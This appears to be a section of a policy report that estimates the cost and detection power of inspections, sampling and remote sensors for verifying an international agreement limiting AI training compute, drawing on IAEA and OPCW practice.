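To have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation at one site, inspectors have to visit 90 percent of all sites. Ten times as many sites therefore require ten times as many visits. If the violator has to use a fixed share of all sites, the number of visits hardly grows:

| Number of sites | Visits for a 90% chance if one site violates | Visits for a 90% chance if 2% of sites violate |
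|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 109 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 115 |

Similarly, an opinion poll of a large country needs hardly more respondents than a poll of a small one, because a poll's accuracy depends mainly on sample size.

The last column applies when an owner splits a fixed stock of chips among more sites. Suppose the stock is 100,000 H100-equivalents and a violator needs 2,000 of them. The violator would need 20 of 1,000 sites if each holds 100 chips, or 200 of 10,000 sites if each holds ten, which is 2 percent in both cases. Having ten times as many sites would then require only six more visits. A violation at just one of the smaller sites would also matter less, because ten chips would take about three years to reach the draft agreement's training limit.

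The column that applies depends on who the violator is. A government can order many sites to take part in a violation, whereas a company acting alone may have only one site. If inspectors also have to catch such a company, the number of visits grows with the number of sites.

A government that uses many sites also has to trust more people to keep the secret. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programs could work even if a developer splits its work over fairly small clusters. An employer may still stop its staff from contacting the authorities, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests regular in-person interviews. Inspectors could hold these during routine visits, which would take perhaps an extra hour or two.

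### Counting the chips at a site

The same reasoning tells inspectors how many chips to check once they arrive. Suppose a site should have *N* chips but *d* of them are missing. If inspectors check *n* chips at random, they overlook all the missing ones with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. To keep this probability down to *β*, they need to check about

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*d*))

For a 90 percent chance of noticing that chips are missing, *β* is 0.1. At that level, inspectors have to check 37 chips at a site with 100 if five are missing. If one chip is missing out of 24, they have to check 22, so at the smallest sites they may as well check every chip.

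The formula assumes that inspectors recognize a fake when they check it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed scale for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice inspections with tests that destroy a sample of the hardware. The researchers who proposed the scale consider that level infeasible for now.

An operator who knows how inspectors choose their samples might take only a few chips from each site. Suppose 1,000 sites have 100 chips each, and a government secretly removes 2,000 chips in total. Inspectors visit 100 sites and check 20 chips at each.

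| How the government takes 2,000 chips | Chance of detection if one missing chip is enough | Chance of detection if inspectors ignore up to two missing chips per site |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 chips from 20 sites | 88% | 88% |
| 20 chips from each of 100 sites | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 chips from each of 1,000 sites | over 99.9% | 0% |

If two chips are missing from a site, inspectors would overlook both at 64 percent of the sites they visit. But they visit 100 such sites, so they would almost certainly detect a missing chip at one or more of them. Spreading the theft across many sites therefore helps the government only if inspectors disregard small discrepancies, which they may have to do because honest owners also make mistakes.

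Adding up the discrepancies from all sites largely solves this problem. In the last row, inspectors check 2,000 chips in total and should find about 40 missing because of the theft. If honest mistakes normally account for ten, a total of 50 is far too high to be chance. The inspectors would then know that chips are disappearing, but not which sites are to blame. They would also need a reliable estimate of the normal error rate, and a government that plans to cheat could inflate that rate by keeping careless records from the start.

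### Visits that come too late

A missing chip will usually still be missing at the next visit, but a training run can begin and end between visits. An operator could start one as soon as the inspectors leave, so the timeliness goal also limits the time between visits.

The breakout times given earlier would require inspectors to visit a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents every 1.2 days and a site with 100 every 117 days, before allowing for the time other governments need to respond. A total stock of 100,000 would take a little over 3,000 visits a year with sites of either size, because splitting the stock creates more sites but lets each go longer between visits. That is about as many field activities as the IAEA carried out worldwide in 2023, and it would cover less than 0.3 percent of the world's current stock.

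Linked sites break this pattern, because twenty of them with 100 chips each could reach the limit together in 5.8 days. At 100 visits a month, inspectors would have only a 32 percent chance of visiting any of the 20 in that time. A 90 percent chance would take 109 visits every 5.8 days, or almost 7,000 a year. The number of visits in the last column of the first table may stay nearly flat, but inspectors have to make them within a very short period.

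Inspectors could make fewer visits if training runs left evidence behind. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that a chip's built-in software should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it is training. Inspectors would later choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, read the records and look for signs of tampering. The operator would have to show which training run produced each fingerprint, so one chip could be enough to expose a forbidden run.

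Shavit estimates the inspection effort for a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a training run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

For runs of a given size, the number of checks is nearly proportional to the chip stock. A run one-tenth as large requires about ten times as many checks. With the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP and a stock of 37 million H100-equivalents, Shavit's formula gives about 2.8 million checks a year, which would require 2,800 inspectors. These checks would cover only runs that continue to at least twice the limit.

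Many existing chips also lack the security features that Shavit's method needs. The operator may have finished and copied the model by the time inspectors find the evidence, so the method is better at deterring violations than at stopping them.

### Predictable and unpredictable visits

Inspections can deter violations even if they don't always detect them. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), inspections deter a violation if the operator expects to gain less from it than from obeying the rules. If the loss from getting caught is four times the gain from an undetected violation, a detection probability of just over 20 percent is enough. If the loss and the gain are equal, the probability has to exceed 50 percent. A government that expects a decisive military advantage might accept almost any risk of punishment.

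Operators can also adapt to the inspectors' schedule. Researchers study this with inspection games, mathematical models in which inspectors with limited resources face an operator who tries to avoid detection. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes games in which inspectors want to find a violation as early as possible from games in which they have to find it before a critical time.

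In one of their models, inspectors take a full inventory of a site at the beginning and end of a period *T* and make *k* shorter visits in between. At each visit they overlook an existing violation with probability *β*. If both sides choose the best strategy, the average time to detection is

*T* / (1 + *k*(1 − *β*))

With full inventories a year apart, one perfectly reliable visit in between reduces the average delay before detection from twelve months to six, and three visits reduce it to three. If inspectors overlook half of all violations, one visit reduces it only to eight months. The inspectorate gains nothing by keeping the visit dates secret. The best dates give the operator the same average delay whether it starts a violation at the beginning of the year or right after any of the visits.

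But this assumes that a violation remains visible once it has started. That is plausible if someone has sold chips, but much less so if someone is misusing them. An operator could pause a forbidden training run before an announced visit and resume it afterwards.

Surprise is much more useful when a violation is short. Suppose a forbidden run takes one month and leaves no evidence, and inspectors can visit in three months of the year. If they announce the months, the operator chooses a different one. If they choose at random, they have a 25 percent chance of catching the run. Dresher published a similar game in 1962, which Avenhaus and Krieger consider probably the first inspection game in the open literature. Later models, including one by von Stengel, allow for several violations. An operator who needs four separate months and chooses them in advance would have about a 75 percent chance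 of being caught. An operator who can see when the inspectors have used up their visits could do better.

*A sequential attribute sampling inspection game for item facilities* (2001) applies the idea of a critical time to inspecting stores of many identical items, which is probably the closest match to inspecting a chip warehouse.

Inspectors also have to choose between frequent and thorough visits. Avenhaus and Krieger give an example in which an operator has to falsify three of 100 items, and inspectors want to detect this within 2.9 months on average. They can make four visits a year and check 40 items each time, or make seven visits and check 18. Seven visits require fewer checks in total (126 rather than 160) but more travel. Four visits are cheapest if the fixed cost of a visit is more than 20 times the cost of checking an item. At five minutes per chip, 20 checks take less than two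 hours, so any site that requires a long journey should have fewer, more thorough visits.

Visits reduce detection time less when they are shared among several similar sites. With *k* visits shared among *S* sites, where *k* is one or two, the average time to detection is *T* × *S* / (*S* + *k*(1 − *β*)). One perfect visit among ten sites reduces it from twelve months to only 10.9. If the same pattern holds for more visits, inspectors need as many perfect visits as there are sites to cut the time in half. These visits are in addition to the full inventories at every site, which would take at least 1,000 visits a year for 1,000 sites.

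When sites are equally easy to check, inspectors should give each the same chance of a visit. Otherwise, they should go more often to sites where they are more likely to miss a violation. If they would notice every violation at one site but only 20 percent of those at another, they should choose the second site five times as often. An AI inspectorate might therefore visit crowded shared data centers more often than a room with three servers.

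### How the IAEA chooses its visits

Nuclear inspectors make both announced and unannounced visits. Under the IAEA's model agreement, they normally give 24 hours' notice before routine inspections of plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a week's notice at most other facilities. They may also make some routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling.

At some fuel factories, the agency uses short-notice random inspections. The operator records movements of material in an electronic mailbox before knowing whether inspectors will come, and cannot change the entries afterwards. Inspectors can compare the records with what they find. A similar system could work for AI chips if operators recorded deliveries, repairs and computing jobs every day. Inspectors could then test records covering many days by visiting even a few sites.

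The IAEA's 2025 report describes how the agency decides how much inspection each country needs. Staff analyze the possible paths to a nuclear weapon and estimate how long each would take. They treat two years or less as near term, two to five years as medium term, and five years or more as long term. Short paths and those that involve sensitive material get higher detection targets. The staff then decide which inspections could meet the targets and how often to carry them out.

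By mid-2025, the agency had applied its revised procedure to 45 countries. In almost all of them, the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell, and in a few it rose slightly. But the agency designed the procedure to fit its existing resources, so the stable number of field activities is weak evidence that this much inspection is enough. The agency wants to rely more on better random selection and new technology.

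An AI inspectorate could treat a group of linked data centers as a short path and isolated university servers as a long one, but only if it can confirm that the servers stay isolated. It would need far shorter time categories than the IAEA's, because even the IAEA's near-term category is much longer than most of the breakout times considered here.

### Chemical plants

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) faces a problem similar to supervising thousands of small AI sites. Many ordinary chemical plants could make ingredients for weapons, far too many for inspectors to visit each one every year. Governments provide the list of sites. The United Kingdom, for example, has to submit detailed declarations each year about sites that work with certain chemicals, according to DESNZ, the British energy ministry.

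The OPCW planned 200 industrial inspections a year for 2024 and 2025, down from 241 before the pandemic. Of these, 130 were at "other chemical production facilities", a broad category that includes many makers of ordinary organic chemicals. The OPCW selects plants partly at random, but also considers geography and what is known about each plant. With roughly 4,000 plants in this category, an average plant has about a 3 percent chance of inspection each year, or about one inspection every 30 years.

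If one of these plants violated the treaty continuously, inspectors would have only that 3 percent chance of reaching it within a year. If 2 percent of the plants violated it, the chance of reaching at least one would be about 93 percent. The arrangement therefore works much better against a large program than against a single plant. Its effectiveness also depends on what inspectors can notice in a day, since visits normally last no more than 24 hours.

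The treaty also caps the number of inspections per country for this category and one other combined, at three plus 5 percent of the country's plants, up to a maximum of 20. Under the same cap, each site in a country with 1,000 AI sites would have at most a 2 percent chance of being visited each year. If 20 of those sites broke the rules, inspectors would have only a 33 percent chance of visiting at least one of them. A government could therefore reduce the chance of detection by splitting its chips among more sites.

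OPCW inspectors' visits to these plants also create work for the host, even when they last only a day. The inspectors give at least five days' notice, and in India the national authority, NACWC, sends its own escorts ahead to help the plant prepare. India received about 25 industrial inspections a year for much of the 2010s, but only seven in 2020 and 14 in 2024.

Five days' notice would be far too long for many AI violations. In that time, an operator could stop a forbidden run or rewire the servers. An eight-chip server fits in a van, so the operator could also fill empty racks with chips borrowed from another site. Serial numbers make borrowing harder unless the operator also changes the labels. Inspectors could visit neighboring sites at the same time so that a server can't appear at two of them, but this requires several teams. Ideally, the notice should be shorter than the time an operator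 needs to hide the violation, which may be minutes for a paused training run.

The exact cost of these inspections to an AI agency is hard to estimate. If 200 inspections a year each required three people for four days, including travel, they would take 2,400 calendar-days in the field. At the IAEA's average cost per calendar-day, that is about €32 million a year, and most sites would still go decades without a visit.

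Unfamiliar sites take much longer to check. In Syria, more than 100 locations may have been involved in the former government's chemical weapons program, according to OPCW (2026). In about a year from March 2025, OPCW staff visited 20 of them, some more than once. They also interviewed experts, took 19 samples and collected roughly 6,000 documents, and the Syrian authorities later handed over more than 50,000 pages. At that pace, a first visit to every location would take about five years. A university server room with a good register would be far quicker to check, but an AI inspectorate might be similarly slow where owners keep poor records or the government has hidden some of its chips.

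### Travel and regional offices

A visit to a small site may take only a few hours, so travel can easily account for most of the inspectors' time. If two inspectors fly out one day, spend the next at one site and fly back the day after, the visit takes six calendar-days in the field, two of them at the site. At 100 visits a month, that is 7,200 days a year, half the IAEA's total in 2023, and would cost about €96 million at the agency's average cost per day.

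If the inspectors instead visit five neighboring sites in one seven-day trip, each visit takes 2.8 inspector-days, and the yearly total falls to 3,360. At €3,700 per inspector-day for salary and travel alone, grouping the visits would save about €14 million a year.

The IAEA also considers how close facilities are to each other when it plans inspections, and tries to pursue several objectives in one visit. But grouping visits makes them less random. Once a team arrives in a city, other operators there may guess that they are next. Even without a warning, grouping can make detection less likely. Suppose inspectors divide 1,000 sites into 200 groups of five and visit 20 groups a month. If the 20 violating sites are all in different groups, the chance of reaching at least one is still 88 percent. If the violating sites fill four groups, the chance falls to 34 percent. Inspectors could reduce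 this risk by changing the groups from month to month and keeping some single visits.

Regional offices, like those the IAEA has in Japan and Canada, shorten trips without requiring such large groups. An inspector who lives within a few hours of most sites can return home the same day, which would reduce the effort for a two-person visit from six calendar-days to two. Living nearby would also make visits at a few hours' notice more practical, since a team from another continent needs flights and perhaps visas, and the visa application may warn the host.

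However, each office has fixed costs. The IAEA recently upgraded the servers in both offices and set up a backup site at the United Nations University for the Tokyo office's computer systems. An AI inspectorate would probably open offices first in countries with hundreds of small sites close together. A country with five sites would be cheaper to supervise from abroad.

Shavit suggests that owners could instead remove the storage drives from their servers and ship the servers to a neutral inspection site, which would keep foreign inspectors out of their buildings. This may be cheaper than sending inspectors on a long journey to check a few chips. But a university with three servers would lose a third of its computing power for each server it ships, possibly for a week or more. Inspectors would also learn nothing about the building or any undeclared chips inside it.

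*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests restricting inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors could check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with the remote monitoring. It treats even these inspections as a long-term goal, noting that the IAEA's model agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. Inspecting only the largest clusters would avoid nearly all the travel described here, but nobody would visit small sites to check whether their monitoring equipment still works.

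## Watching sites remotely with sensors

Sensors could monitor sites between inspections. A small site could have cameras, seals, power meters and network monitors that send readings to the inspectorate, and its chips could report their location. Inspectors would then travel mainly when a reading looks wrong. The savings depend on what inspectors can verify with each device and how often someone has to visit to repair it.

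### What each device can show

| Device | What it can show | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and seals | Whether someone opened a rack or moved a chip | In routine use at nuclear sites | They do not show what a chip computes |
| Power meters | Whether chips are off, and roughly how much they work | Ordinary meters exist, but rival states would need ones they both trust | Permitted and forbidden work can draw the same power |
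| Network monitors | What data passes between chips, or how much | Trusted versions still need development | The strongest versions need new hardware near the chip |
| Chips that attest their location | A chip's approximate position | Needs new chips or an added processor, and better security | Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its position |

Inspectors could use cameras and seals immediately if governments let them in. A seal on each rack would show whether anyone had opened it, and a camera would show what they took out. Repairs complicate this, because the operator has to break a seal to replace a chip. At the 5 percent yearly repair rate assumed earlier for a hub, the operator of a site with 100 chips would have to explain about five openings a year, and the operator of a hub with 100,000 chips would have to explain 5,000. If there are too many racks to seal, inspectors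 could monitor the edge of the room instead. The IAEA uses laser curtains to detect anyone entering a storage area. By the end of 2024 it had installed them at five facilities as an alternative to sealing each container.

An operator might try to feed a camera old images. The IAEA guards against this with cryptographic keys, including on cameras that governments own. Simpler tricks are harder to rule out because a failed lamp or a stack of boxes can hide a rack without anyone touching the camera.

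Power meters are most useful for chips that must stay off. For running chips, a meter limits how much work the operator can hide, because the declared jobs have to account for the electricity used. A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would use 32 percent of the yearly computing time at a site with 100 H100s and 3 percent at a site with 1,000, compared with the 0.03 percent calculated earlier for a hub with 100,000. If 1 percent of the computing time remains unexplained, inspectors can rule out a complete run at the two smaller sites but not at the hub. Small sites lose this advantage if they work together, because a thousand sites with 100 chips each could hide more than 30 such runs a year in their unexplained 1 percent, as many as the hub.

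A meter also measures electricity rather than computation. An operator could declare an inefficient program, run a faster version, and use the time saved for forbidden work. Baker and colleagues therefore say researchers still need ways to estimate how efficiently a job could run and how much power it should then draw. Scher and Thiergart expect that a job will be hard to identify from its power use when a government is trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the operator's code could help, because inspectors could record the power use of known jobs.

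A network tap copies the data passing between chips so that software can check whether it matches the declared work. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers could add some versions to existing chips, but they still have to design suitable taps or find them among existing products. States would also need trusted machines to analyze the data. A much simpler monitor would measure only how much data leaves the building. It would reveal few secrets and could warn inspectors that a supposedly isolated site was working with others. However, a violator might hide the traffic among permitted transfers or lay a second cable.

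A chip can attest its location by answering a query from a server at a known place and signing the answer with a secret key. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the query, the chip must be less than 200 kilometers away. The chip can seem farther away by answering late, but it can't seem closer. This can show that a chip is still in the country, but not that it is still in its declared building. Someone who extracts the key can leave a device with a copy of it near the server and move the real chip anywhere.

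Cameras and building-level meters add to *f*, the fixed cost per site, so their total cost rises when a stock of chips is split among more sites. Security processors attached to individual chips add to *c*, the cost per chip, which stays the same however many buildings the chips are in. Scher and Thiergart describe one such processor that could save snapshots of a chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. In 2024 they thought developers could probably design and test a version for existing chips in less than two years. If it withstood tampering by a determined government, it would weaken the financial argument for consolidating chips.

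### What the IAEA's equipment has saved

The IAEA maintained 1,376 cameras in 2023 and 1,359 at the end of 2024, when they were at 231 facilities, or about six at each. Over a longer period, the number of shared cameras that belong to national or regional authorities rose from 195 in 2019, according to the IAEA (2020), to 411 in 2024, so the slight fall in the total does not mean less surveillance. The IAEA received data remotely from 165 facilities in 2023 and 167 in 2024, which is only 12 percent of all places under safeguards.

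In the year to June 2025, the availability of the agency's cameras, electronic seals and other measuring systems exceeded 99.9 percent, which the agency attributes to duplicate components and preventive maintenance. It calculates availability as one minus the ratio of failures to uses, so the figure does not show how long each failure lasted. A camera that fails once in a thousand uses might be out for a minute or for weeks. At an AI site where a violation takes 12 days, the length of an outage matters more than the number of failures.

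Estimates of the inspection time saved by remote monitoring are rare. The IAEA put the saving at about 277 inspector-days in 2010. The network has grown since then, so the saving may now be larger, but 277 days is about 2 percent of the calendar-days the agency spent in the field in 2023. Installing, maintaining and supporting equipment took 1,133 days of field work in 2019, not counting travel and rest. That work covered all the agency's field equipment, much of which does things that visits cannot, such as monitoring a storage hall every night.

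Total field effort has not fallen either. Between 2018 and 2024, the number of facilities sending data remotely rose 22 percent, from 137 to 167, while calendar-days in the field rose 9 percent. Effort might have risen faster without the equipment, because the agency had more material and more places to inspect. Inspectors may also have used the time they saved for other checks. An AI inspectorate should not assume that sensors will shrink its field staff.

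The clearest attempt to replace inspectors' work with equipment is in Canada. Its CANDU reactors can change fuel while running, so inspectors have no single annual refueling to attend. The IAEA and Canada are adding equipment at the reactors and at the stores for their used fuel. By mid-2025, they had finished installing cameras at one site and agreed on specifications for one of three stores, but were still discussing the cost and funding of other installations. The savings could be large, since safeguards in Canada cost the IAEA's regular budget about €11.9 million in 2019. So far, however, the project mainly shows that the change can take a long time, even with a cooperative government.

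People also have to review the camera images. The IAEA has approved machine learning for reviewing surveillance images at seven facilities in Canada and tested it successfully for one in Japan. It reports that this substantially reduces inspectors' review time but gives no figure. Suppose an AI inspectorate has 1,000 sites with six cameras each, and a person needs ten minutes to review a day of images from one camera. The reviews would take 1,000 hours a day and require about 220 employees. If software cut the review time by 90%, 22 employees would be enough. Today's AI models should make such software easier to build, but inspectors would have to test it against people who know how it works and are trying to fool it.

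The planned mixed-oxide fuel plant in Japan, which will make reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium, is at the other extreme. The IAEA's draft plan relies heavily on unattended measurements and remote data transmission. Contractors have already built four systems that measure the material inside sealed work boxes, although Japan does not expect to finish the main building until March 2028. Developing equipment for a single site can make sense when the plant is this sensitive. Small AI sites instead need a standard set of devices that a technician can install in almost any server room.

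### Costs paid once and costs that repeat

Development is the one part of remote monitoring that clearly costs less per site as the number of sites grows. An inspectorate pays only once to design a device, write its software and have all governments certify that it reports accurately and does not collect secret information. If developing a set of AI sensors cost $40 million, as much as the CargoScan X-ray machine, that would be $4 million per site for ten hubs, $40,000 for 1,000 small sites and $4,000 for 10,000.

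Even these costs recur with each generation of equipment. The IAEA has almost finished replacing its older cameras and has started to replace its electronic seals. In mid-2025 it had about 55,600 registered items, from field equipment to laboratory instruments and software, which had cost over €259 million. In 2019 it spent about €10 million on equipment and intangible assets such as software. At that pace, replacing everything would take about 26 years, much longer than most cameras and computers last. The agency expects that, starting in the late 2020s, its replacement needs will exceed the level of past contributions. An AI inspectorate that budgets only for the first installation would also run short of money when its equipment needed replacing.

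At every site, the inspectorate also has to buy the devices and send technicians to install, maintain and repair them. The IAEA's registered items cost about €4,700 each on average. At that price, six cameras, two electronic seals, a power meter and a transmitter would cost €47,000, or about €7,000 a year if they last seven years. This is only a rough estimate because the average covers very varied equipment. Network taps and location-attesting processors would add to the total, but they have no established price yet.

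Maintenance can easily cost more than the devices. The 1,133 days of technical work in 2019 come to 4.3 days for each facility with cameras. If travel and rest add half as much again, and a technician costs as much as an inspector, maintenance costs about €24,000 per facility a year. Chip sites should need less maintenance than nuclear plants because they have no radiation detectors to calibrate. But a technician spends as much time traveling as an inspector does, even to replace one power supply.

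### False alarms

Suppose a site without a violation has a 1 percent chance of triggering an alarm in any month. Ten hubs would cause about one false alarm a year, 1,000 sites would cause ten a month, and 10,000 sites would cause 100 a month. A call and live video might settle many of them, but a broken seal or a blocked camera needs a visit. If every alarm at the 1,000 sites led to a separate trip by two inspectors, the 120 trips a year would cost about €2.7 million in salaries and travel.

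A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per site is already hard to achieve, because each site has several devices. IAEA facilities that send data remotely have between 11 and 12 data streams on average. To meet that rate with 12 streams, each stream could cause only one false alarm in about 100 years. Individual chips would cause far more alarms. If 5 percent of the world's 37 million H100-equivalents fail each year and failed chips stop responding to location queries, about 5,000 chips would stop responding every day, regardless of how many buildings they are in.

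Inspectors can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold at which a reading counts as suspicious, but they then miss more violations. Suppose a sensor's normal readings follow a bell curve, and a violation raises the reading by three standard deviations. If the inspectorate can afford only ten follow-ups a month, it has to raise the threshold as the number of sites grows:

| Number of sites | False alarms allowed per site each month | Chance of missing a violation in one month |
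|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 54% |

The inspectorate would have to follow up 100 alarms a month to keep the chance of a miss at 25 percent with 10,000 sites. If it followed up fewer, each site would cost no more to watch, but the chance of a miss would rise.

Long violations are easier to catch because the sensor has several chances. A site with 100 chips needs almost four months for a run of 10^24 FLOP. If the errors in different months are unrelated, the chance of missing the violation falls from 54 percent in one month to about 8 percent over four. A site with 1,000 chips would finish the run within the first month.

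Combining two different sensors helps more than adjusting one. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in 5 percent of months, and inspectors respond only when both sound an alarm. Both give a false alarm in only 0.25 percent of months, and inspectors miss 17 percent of violations in a month. A single sensor adjusted to that false-alarm rate would miss 42 percent. This works only if the sensors' errors are independent, but a power cut can disturb the camera and the meter at once.

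Operators could also exploit false alarms. If 1,000 sites produce 120 of them a year and at most one or two real violations, inspectors will get used to finding broken lamps and loose cables. A government could cause harmless faults for months and start a violation once the inspectors respond more slowly. Inspectors could limit this by following up a random share of even the least suspicious alarms in person.

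### How many visits sensors can replace

The case for sensors is strongest at sites where a violation takes days or weeks. A visit by two inspectors costs about €22,000 if they travel to only one site. Visiting a site with 1,000 chips every 12 days would cost about €675,000 a year, and visiting a site with 100 chips every 117 days would cost about €69,000 a year. The table gives the estimated cost of monitoring a site remotely and inspecting it once a year.

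| Yearly cost of one site with sensors | People review all images | Software removes nine-tenths of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | €7,000 | €7,000 |
| Installation and maintenance | €24,000 | €24,000 |
| One inspection | €22,000 | €22,000 |
| Follow-up of false alarms | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Image review | €35,000 | €3,500 |
| Total | €91,000 | about €60,000 |

Even if the larger site needed twice as much of everything, sensors would save more than €490,000 a year there. At the site with 100 chips, sensors would save about €9,000 with the review software, but without it they would cost €22,000 more than visits. Very small isolated sites therefore gain little unless the yearly inspection team also does the maintenance, which could avoid most of the technicians' travel. But if the small sites can work together, inspectors would have to visit so often that sensors are probably the only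 affordable option.

The IAEA also sees remote monitoring as a way to use its resources better, and its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists expanding such monitoring among the priorities for which the agency seeks support. The agency can rely on cameras and seals because it mainly needs to know whether nuclear material has moved. The estimate above covers the same kind of monitoring for chips, but not checking what running chips compute, which would need network taps, repeated computations or trustworthy chips.

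Sites watched by sensors still need visits, because somebody has to confirm that the camera still points at the right rack, that nobody has opened the meter, and that the serial numbers belong to working chips. For chips in use, sensors probably only delay these visits, and the draft agreement also relies on physical access at first. For chips that are switched off under seal, the delay itself is valuable, because a working camera and meter can reduce four visits a year to one without leaving a long period unobserved.

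### When access ends

Sensors can also help when inspectors cannot travel. In Ukraine, the IAEA's cameras, seals and remote data transmission have helped maintain continuity of knowledge at facilities that inspectors could not always reach because of the war. Remote monitoring depends on the host government keeping the equipment connected.

In February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the 2015 nuclear agreement, including the additional monitoring. Cameras continued to record for a time, but Iran kept the recordings, and in June 2022 it had the cameras installed under the agreement taken down. The IAEA lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran was making and where they were. Reinstalling the cameras would not have restored that knowledge, because they could not show what had happened while they were gone.

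Ordinary inspections continued until military attacks on Iran began on 13 June 2025. The IAEA then stopped its verification work in the country and decided by the end of the month to withdraw all its inspectors (IAEA, 2026). The agency aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, so its check of Iran's declared stock was overdue by the end of July, as it reminded the Iranian government (IAEA, 2026).

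Inspectors later regained part of their access. In March, the IAEA's director general told its board that Iran had continued to let inspectors into facilities that the attacks had not affected, but had withheld other reports and access that its safeguards agreement requires (IAEA, 2026). In June, the director general told the board that all field verification had in fact stopped in February (IAEA, 2026). By June, the agency had been unable to verify the enriched uranium for nearly a year, about twelve times as long as its own timeliness goal allows.

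A government could cut off AI sensors just as easily. If one site among 1,000 stops transmitting, it may have a broken router, but if all the sites in a country stop at once, the inspectorate knows within minutes that something is wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so other governments would not have to wait for proof of a forbidden training run. Sensors at small sites would give this warning about as quickly as resident inspectors at a hub, but no inspector would be there to cut the power.

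After a long gap in monitoring, inspectors would have to locate the chips again. They could not reconstruct what the chips had computed, and the operator might have trained a model and copied it elsewhere during the gap. Outsiders would also have fewer clues than they have about nuclear programs. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* lists satellite images, airborne radioactive particles and seismic data as the remaining sources of information on North Korea's program. A data center produces no radioactive particles or seismic signals, and a small one is hard to recognize even in satellite images.

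The recount would take longer if the chips were spread out. Suppose ten pairs of inspectors work every day. If the chips were in ten hubs of 100,000 each, the inspectors could check 4,500 chips per hub in about seven weeks. If the same million chips were spread across 1,000 sites and each visit took a pair three days including travel, visiting every site would take ten months.

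## A worked estimate for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sites

The unit costs from nuclear inspection are enough for a rough estimate of an AI inspectorate's cost. Suppose an agreement covers 10 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the likely world stock, spread evenly over 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 sites. Each site then holds one million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000 H100-equivalents. For simplicity, the estimate treats every chip as an H100. A real stock would contain fewer but more powerful chips, so checking them would take somewhat less work.

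### The model and its inputs

The total yearly cost is

*C* = *H* + *fS* + *cN* + *A*

*H* is the cost of headquarters, which now includes the search for undeclared sites (*U* in the earlier formula), and *A* is the cost of following up alarms. The other letters mean the same as before, except that *N* now counts only the chips that inspectors deal with. That is the whole stock at sites with resident inspectors, because they attend every repair and delivery, but only the chips checked at sites with visiting inspectors.

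| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an H100 | about €29,000 | Measured (2025) |
| Salary and benefits per employee | €157,000 a year | Borrowed from the IAEA |
| Headquarters | €137 million a year, 573 people | Borrowed from the IAEA |
| Field days per traveling inspector | 52 a year | Borrowed from the IAEA |
| Salary and travel per field day | €3,700 | Borrowed from the IAEA |
| Staff for posts and management where inspectors are resident | 25.2 per site | Assumed |
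| Staff for hall checks, repairs and deliveries at these sites | 7.3 per 100,000 chips | Assumed |
| Trusted machine for repeating computations at these sites | 128 H100s, replaced every four years | Assumed size, measured price |
| One visit | Two people, six field days in total, 60 chips checked | Assumed |
| Sensor devices | €7,000 a year per set | IAEA price, assumed number of devices |
| Sensor installation and maintenance | €24,000 a year per set | Borrowed from the IAEA, in part assumed |
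| Image review with software | €3,500 a year per set | Assumed |
| Chips covered by one set of sensors | Up to 10,000 at one site | Assumed |
| False alarms | 1% per set each month, one trip each | Assumed |
| Analysts for site files, except where inspectors are resident | One per 50 sites | Assumed |
| Chance that visitors notice misuse in progress | 50% | Assumed |
| Chance that sensors reveal a violation they can register | 75% | Assumed |

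The price is the only input measured on AI hardware. It comes from Scher and colleagues' figure of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. The headquarters figure is the IAEA's €190.2 million for 2023 minus salaries and travel for its field days. It includes money for some things an AI inspectorate would not need, such as laboratories for uranium samples, but an AI inspectorate would have to search for data centers instead. The headquarters figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

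With these inputs, a site with resident inspectors has a fixed cost of about €4.9 million a year, including €0.9 million for the trusted machine. Each chip adds €11.50. The earlier hub estimate was higher because it included a share of headquarters in the cost of each employee. A single visit costs about €22,000, including roughly €4,600 for the five hours of checking chips, or €77 per chip.

The table below gives the chance of catching each of two violations. In the first, the operator of one site uses all its chips for a forbidden training run of 10^24 FLOP and leaves no trace. The run takes 17 minutes with a million chips and 12 days with 1,000. Visits and sensors can detect the run only while it is in progress, but resident inspectors have until the end of the day to find a false entry in the register.

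In the second case, a government removes 1 percent of all chips (100,000) from as few sites as possible, and inspectors have one month to notice. The IAEA (2025) has the same timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium. One month would be a sensible limit for chips if the government needed longer than that to install and connect them elsewhere.

### Results

Staff numbers and costs include headquarters.

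| Arrangement | Sites | Staff | Equipment (€ million a year) | Total cost (€ million a year) | Misuse at one site | Removal of 1% of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent presence | 10 | 1,560 | 9 | 301 | 90% | over 99% |
| | 100 | 3,820 | 92 | 740 | 90% | over 99% |
| | 1,000 | 26,500 | 920 | 5,130 | 90% | over 99% |
| | 10,000 | 253,000 | 9,200 | 49,000 | 90% | over 99% |
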